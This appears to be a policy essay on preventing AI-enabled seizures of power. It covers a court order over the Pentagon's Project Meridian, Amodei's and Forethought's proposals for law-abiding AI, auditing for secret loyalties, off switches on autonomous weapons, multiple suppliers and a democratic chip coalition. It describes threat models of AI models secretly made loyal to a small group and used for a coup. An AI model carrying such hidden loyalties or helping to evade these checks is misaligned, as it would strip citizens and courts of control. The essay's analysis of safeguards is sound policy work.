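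On 23 November, Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon to preserve Project Meridian's emails, text messages and drafts, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The Pentagon had said it would keep its records anyway. Jackson replied that it was asking for trust without verification, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. Her order makes it unlawful to destroy the records, but it doesn't open the meetings, and she hasn't yet ruled on whether the project is legal.

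Congress has stronger powers because it can refuse money and pass laws, but it also needs information. Defense Daily reports that Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work, and to coordinate with the White House on the request. If a committee asked an AI company what it was building for the army, the president's staff could prepare for the answer before the committee heard it.

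Amodei proposes laws to better protect ordinary people from a government with AI. American agencies can now buy personal data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk, and he would end this. He would also give anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. If the state stopped the retired bus driver's pension, she could prepare her appeal with a model as good as the one the officials used. This would help her a lot against a careless ministry, but not against controllers who had secretly made both models loyal to themselves.

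### AI that answers to the law

If robots replaced soldiers, a court would lose the people who now carry out its orders or refuse to defy them. Forethought and Amodei both want any AI that replaces soldiers to do the same.

Forethought recommends that developers train AI to follow the law, and train the AI that does research to refuse to insert secret loyalties or bypass security. Several independent groups would try to make the models break these rules. Auditors would examine each model, its training data and its training code. Security would have to be strong enough to stop the company's senior executives from secretly making a version without safeguards.

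Amodei's essay focuses on fully autonomous weapons. He wants them, and any system that directs them, to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers instead of blindly following commands. A legal panel or the courts could hold an "off switch", developers could train the weapons to recognise legitimate authority, or both. He would also ban the use of these weapons inside the United States, and would prefer the ban to cover the police.

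An off switch on AI weapons would let a judge stop an illegal operation even if no officer cooperated. But a president who wanted the weapons for himself might have them built without the switch, and an enemy who stole the codes could disarm the country. Training the weapons to refuse illegal orders would avoid the risk of stolen codes, but everyone would have to trust that the training had worked.

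The Washington ruling makes all this harder for a developer to offer, because the majority accepted that Claude's training could make it a supply chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* argues that the government could now act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its plans. A model that refuses only unlawful orders should be easier to defend, because the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses. But the defense secretary may consider some of the orders it refuses lawful.

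Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers, so that one disloyal company can't control the whole force. Suppose an army buys all its robots from one supplier, and there is a 5% chance that they are secretly disloyal. If it instead buys a quarter from each of four suppliers, each with an independent 5% chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least three-quarters of the robots are disloyal is only about 0.05%. But the chance that at least a quarter are disloyal rises to about 19%.

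Having four suppliers is much safer than having one if plotters need most of the army, but more dangerous if a quarter of it is enough. A small force can win if the rest of the army stands aside, so the loyal robots would have to defend the constitution as well as refuse to attack it. Forethought also proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. This rule would limit even a president whose robots always obeyed.

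### Countries over one another

Other countries can do little about how a powerful state uses AI at home, but they may be able to stop it from ruling them. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. Members would defend one another and reject the use of AI for repression. He considers this urgent because he thinks a country three years behind in AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing a Second World War army.

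Such a coalition could also check its leading member, if the Netherlands and Taiwan threatened that member with a chip embargo early enough. But Amodei intends the pressure mainly for outsiders. He wants to make staying out of the coalition less and less attractive, although each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. A poor country that needed the coalition's medicines might have to accept rules it had no part in writing. To that country, the coalition could look a lot like the controllers, so it would matter a great deal whether the country could join on equal terms.

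Amodei's company would also benefit from a policy that kept chips from Chinese competitors. This is a reason to want independent judgements of who counts as an adversary, though it doesn't make him wrong.

### When safeguards backfire

Each attempt to restrain one group gives power to another. Putting the government in charge, the most natural way to stop a company's executives from misusing AI, may only change who controls it. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, one official would have decided what Claude could do for the army, and Anthropic's two restrictions would no longer have applied. Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of powerful AI, so he wants checks on both.

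A single national AI project would narrow control further. It would be easier to guard against spies and wouldn't have to race domestic rivals. But employees who objected would have no competing laboratory to join, and a president who captured the project would have sole control of the country's best AI. Forethought advises against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and wants any plan to centralise it to include protections against a coup.

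If everyone can download the strongest AI, a small group can't keep it to themselves, but attackers can download it too, and no one can take it back from them. If one user in a million wanted to destroy a city, as in Bostrom's example, giving 10 million people a model that could help them do it would arm about ten attackers. Giving the model to only ten institutions might arm none, but it wouldn't spread power much if the president appointed the heads of all ten.

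Forethought proposes sharing the strongest capabilities with several independent bodies, so that each can check the others without giving the public dangerous tools. A legislature, a court and a few competing companies could each have a model good enough to examine what the government's model was doing. Whoever chooses these bodies would still gain some power. The arrangement would work best if the bodies were funded by different sources and no one could dismiss all their leaders.

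Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still expects the safeguards to help, because a leader can't remove all of them alone, and some people will only think of seizing power if they see an easy opportunity. It also argues that even the most powerful people have good reason to support strong safeguards while none of them knows who will come out ahead. Someone who is clearly ahead no longer has that reason.
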